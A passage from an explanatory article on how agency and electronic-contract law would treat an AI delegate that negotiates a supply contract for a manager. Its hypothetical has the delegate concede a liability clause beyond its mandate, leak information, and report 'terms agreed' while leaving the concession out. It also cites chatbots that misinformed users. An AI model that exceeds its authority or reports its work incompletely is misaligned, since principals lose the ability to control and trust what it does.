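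A colleague would also have a duty to tell the manager anything they had reason to know she would want to hear, including Lind's objection. If they didn't, the law could still treat her company as knowing it. Trans-Lex's *Attribution of knowledge to principal* (2020) justifies this rule by saying that principals shouldn't be able to plead ignorance of what their agents knew. So if Lind warned the colleague that a port might close in March, the company would struggle to claim later that it hadn't been told. The manager might have a claim against the colleague, but not against Lind.

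### Approving a deal without knowing what is in it

If the colleague exceeded their authority, the manager could still approve the deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The deal would then count as though she had authorized it from the start. According to DeMott's *Ratification*, the approval is effective only if the principal knows all the material facts. A model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, requires "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events".

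DeMott describes a Colorado lawyer who settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client then accepted $25,000 from a fund that compensates clients of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that by taking this money he had approved the settlement. The court wouldn't reach that conclusion without more facts, because he had signed nothing that approved the settlement. Likewise, a manager who replies "Great, thanks" to a recap that reads "terms agreed" hasn't clearly approved a concession the recap leaves out.

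The Restatement reserves this protection for principals who don't realize that they lack some of the facts, so a manager who knows her recaps are unreliable and approves them anyway may lose it. If she tells Lind that she is happy with everything the two sides agreed, and Lind arranges insurance on that basis, a court might not let the manager later deny that she approved. Even silence can count as approval if their past dealings would lead Lind to expect a prompt objection. The manager also usually can't keep the price cut and reject the concession made to get it, because most of the legal systems DeMott compares don't let a principal approve only part of a deal.

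### Why an AI delegate is not an agent in law

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons who both consent to it. Kleinberger (2011) states that a machine or computer program can't be an agent, even when it acts as an intermediary. The manager's delegate therefore owes her no legal duty to report Lind's objection, and she can't sue it for leaving the objection out. But she might have a claim against the company that provides it. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* suggests a court could treat the provider of such software as the customer's agent.

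US law on electronic contracts mostly attributes what software does to the person using it. The main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer. The Massachusetts General Court's version of the key provision, *Section 14*, allows an "electronic agent" to form a contract with a person, and two such programs to form one with each other even if no individual knew about or reviewed the terms.

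The manager is therefore unlikely to avoid being bound by a contract merely because she hadn't read her recap. But the provision only establishes that a contract can be formed this way. Ordinary contract law determines whether "We can probably live with that" counts as acceptance, and the word "probably" makes that less likely.

UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a United Nations template that countries can choose to enact, attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to take that action, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome doesn't by itself change this, but a separate article limits when the other party can rely on an action that the user couldn't reasonably have expected.

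These rules could leave the manager worse off than if she had sent a colleague. Her instructions to a colleague would help decide whether the concession bound her company. If the law treats the AI delegate's words as her own, her instructions may matter much less, and she would have to argue about what Lind should have realized.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal took the same approach. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but another page on the website ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the website and that Moffatt had no reason to check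 one page against another. It awarded him $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal hears small claims, and it held Air Canada liable for careless misinformation, not for a contract the chatbot had made. The closest parallel in the supplier call would be a false statement that Lind relied on. If the delegate falsely told her the buyer was insured against late deliveries, and she lowered her price as a result, the manager probably couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

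In January 2026, China's Hangzhou Internet Court reached a different result on different facts. An AI system had invented a university campus, then told a user that it would compensate him if it was wrong. The court rejected his claim because the AI couldn't make binding statements of its own and the developer hadn't authorized it to make them for the company, according to Sixth Tone. Neither side appealed, the law firm Gowling WLG reports. The manager would find it harder to use this defence because she sent her delegate to speak for her.

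In the United States, the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 on the AI company Perplexity's software, which shops on Amazon for its users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the judges thought it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity. This view also attributes the software's action to its user, but the case was about unauthorized access to computers. HaystackID notes that the ruling was preliminary and left open how contract law might apply to companies that operate such agents.

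None of these decisions concerned a concession that software made aloud in a negotiation. AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarizes a 2026 paper by Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman. They expect courts to apply doctrines that weren't designed for autonomous agents, with costly and unpredictable results. The manager would do better to agree on the delegate's powers with the supplier beforehand than to leave them to a court.

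### Minute 31 under three mandates

Suppose the call ends at 10:45 on Tuesday, and the manager's mandate covers the whole contract, including liability. What she needs to know and how soon depend on how much power the mandate gives the delegate.

The manager might let the delegate discuss terms but not agree to any, and tell Lind so before the call. "We can probably live with that" would then be an opinion, and Lind would have little reason to treat it as final. The manager would still need to learn that Lind may expect the clause to be dropped, preferably the same day, before Lind briefs her lawyers. A summary that read "terms agreed" should alarm the manager enough to open the transcript, because the delegate had no power to agree to anything. If the manager had told only the delegate about the limit, Lind could more easily argue that she had relied on what the delegate said.

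The manager might instead let the delegate agree subject to her confirmation within 48 hours. The deal would lapse if she had not replied by 10:45 on Thursday. To have time to consult a lawyer, she would need a list of every changed term by Wednesday morning, including clause 14 and the price cut that followed. If she read only "terms agreed" and replied "Confirmed", she could give up the clause herself. She might not be able to argue that she lacked the material facts, because her reply would be the acceptance, and its effect generally depends on what Lind would reasonably take it to mean.

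She can reduce this risk by writing out the terms in her reply:

> We confirm $100 a unit and delivery by March 14. Every other clause stays as it was in the draft we sent you before the call.

If Lind thought the clause was gone, she would probably object when she read this. The manager would then learn of the disagreement even if it wasn't in her summary.

With full power, the delegate could bind the manager's company during the call. If Lind asked, "So we have a deal, without clause 14?" and the delegate said yes, the manager would probably have lost the clause before her own meeting ended. If the delegate said only "We can probably live with that", she could argue that nobody had accepted the change, but the argument would take time and damage goodwill.

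In either case, she would need to know about the exchange before she relied on the clause, for example by promising her own customers compensation for late orders. If she found out in time, she could buy insurance or offer her customers less. "Terms agreed" might be accurate under this mandate, so it would give her no reason to check. She might not learn what the delegate had agreed to until a shipment was late and the supplier refused to pay.

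### What a confirmation period costs

The 48 hours protect the manager partly at the supplier's expense. DeMott compares the power to approve a deal later to an option, because the principal can see how the market moves before deciding. Suppose the delegate provisionally agrees to buy 1,000 units at $100 each, and by Thursday the market price is equally likely to be $98 or $102. The manager confirms if the price rises, but if it falls, she refuses and buys elsewhere for $2,000 less. On average, waiting saves her $1,000 and costs the supplier the same amount. The supplier may also turn away other customers while it waits, so Lind could reasonably ask for a higher price or a shorter deadline.

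Legal systems disagree about how to share this risk when an agent exceeds their authority. The Restatement lets the other party withdraw before the principal approves the deal, while English law doesn't. In Germany, the other party can demand an answer from the principal, and two weeks of silence count as a refusal. An early version of a set of European contract principles treated such silence as approval, but a later version reversed this. The manager's silence should mean refusal, because she is most likely to stay silent when her summary has given her no reason to object.

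A confirmation period also makes the delegate less useful. The delegate can't accept a discount that expires when the call ends, and Lind may save her best offer for someone who can commit during the call. If the manager's delegates made ten provisional agreements a week, the manager would have ten deadlines a week and might start confirming agreements without reading the terms.

She could let the delegate settle price and delivery at once and leave everything else for confirmation if the terms were unrelated. But the price depends on who bears the liability, so the delegate would have to leave both for the manager to confirm as a package.

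The fairest arrangement is probably one that both sides accept before the call. UNCITRAL's model law gives priority to a procedure the parties have agreed on. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for businesses, although the European Law Institute hasn't adopted them. The manager and Lind could agree that neither company is bound until both sign a written list of terms, and that either can withdraw until then. Many companies would sign a written contract for a purchase of this size anyway, so the extra delay might be small. For a routine order worth a few hundred dollars, the delegate should have full power up to a spending limit, because a two-day wait could cost more than the occasional mistake.

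### What she cannot take back

A right to refuse the deal won't necessarily repair the relationship. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, reports that a car dealer withdrew its chatbot's offer because the offer was too generous. Even if a dealer is entitled to do this, the customer may not trust its next offer. Similarly, Lind may stop trusting the delegate and insist on dealing with the manager in person, which would defeat the purpose of sending it.

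Lind may also think the manager has changed her mind, because people who met a stand-in in Bai and colleagues' study took its answers as the absent person's own. If the manager called that evening and admitted that her software had spoken too loosely, the explanation would be embarrassing but believable. If she called three weeks later, Lind might suspect that the buyer had found a better deal and was using the software as an excuse.

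Leaked information is even harder to deal with. Suppose the delegate also mentioned that the buyer could wait two more weeks for delivery, and got nothing in return. Every mandate that let the delegate share this fact carries the same risk, even one with a confirmation period, because that period applies only to agreements. But if the manager finds out the same evening, she can still ask for a lower price in exchange for the later date, before Lind builds the extra two weeks into the factory schedule.
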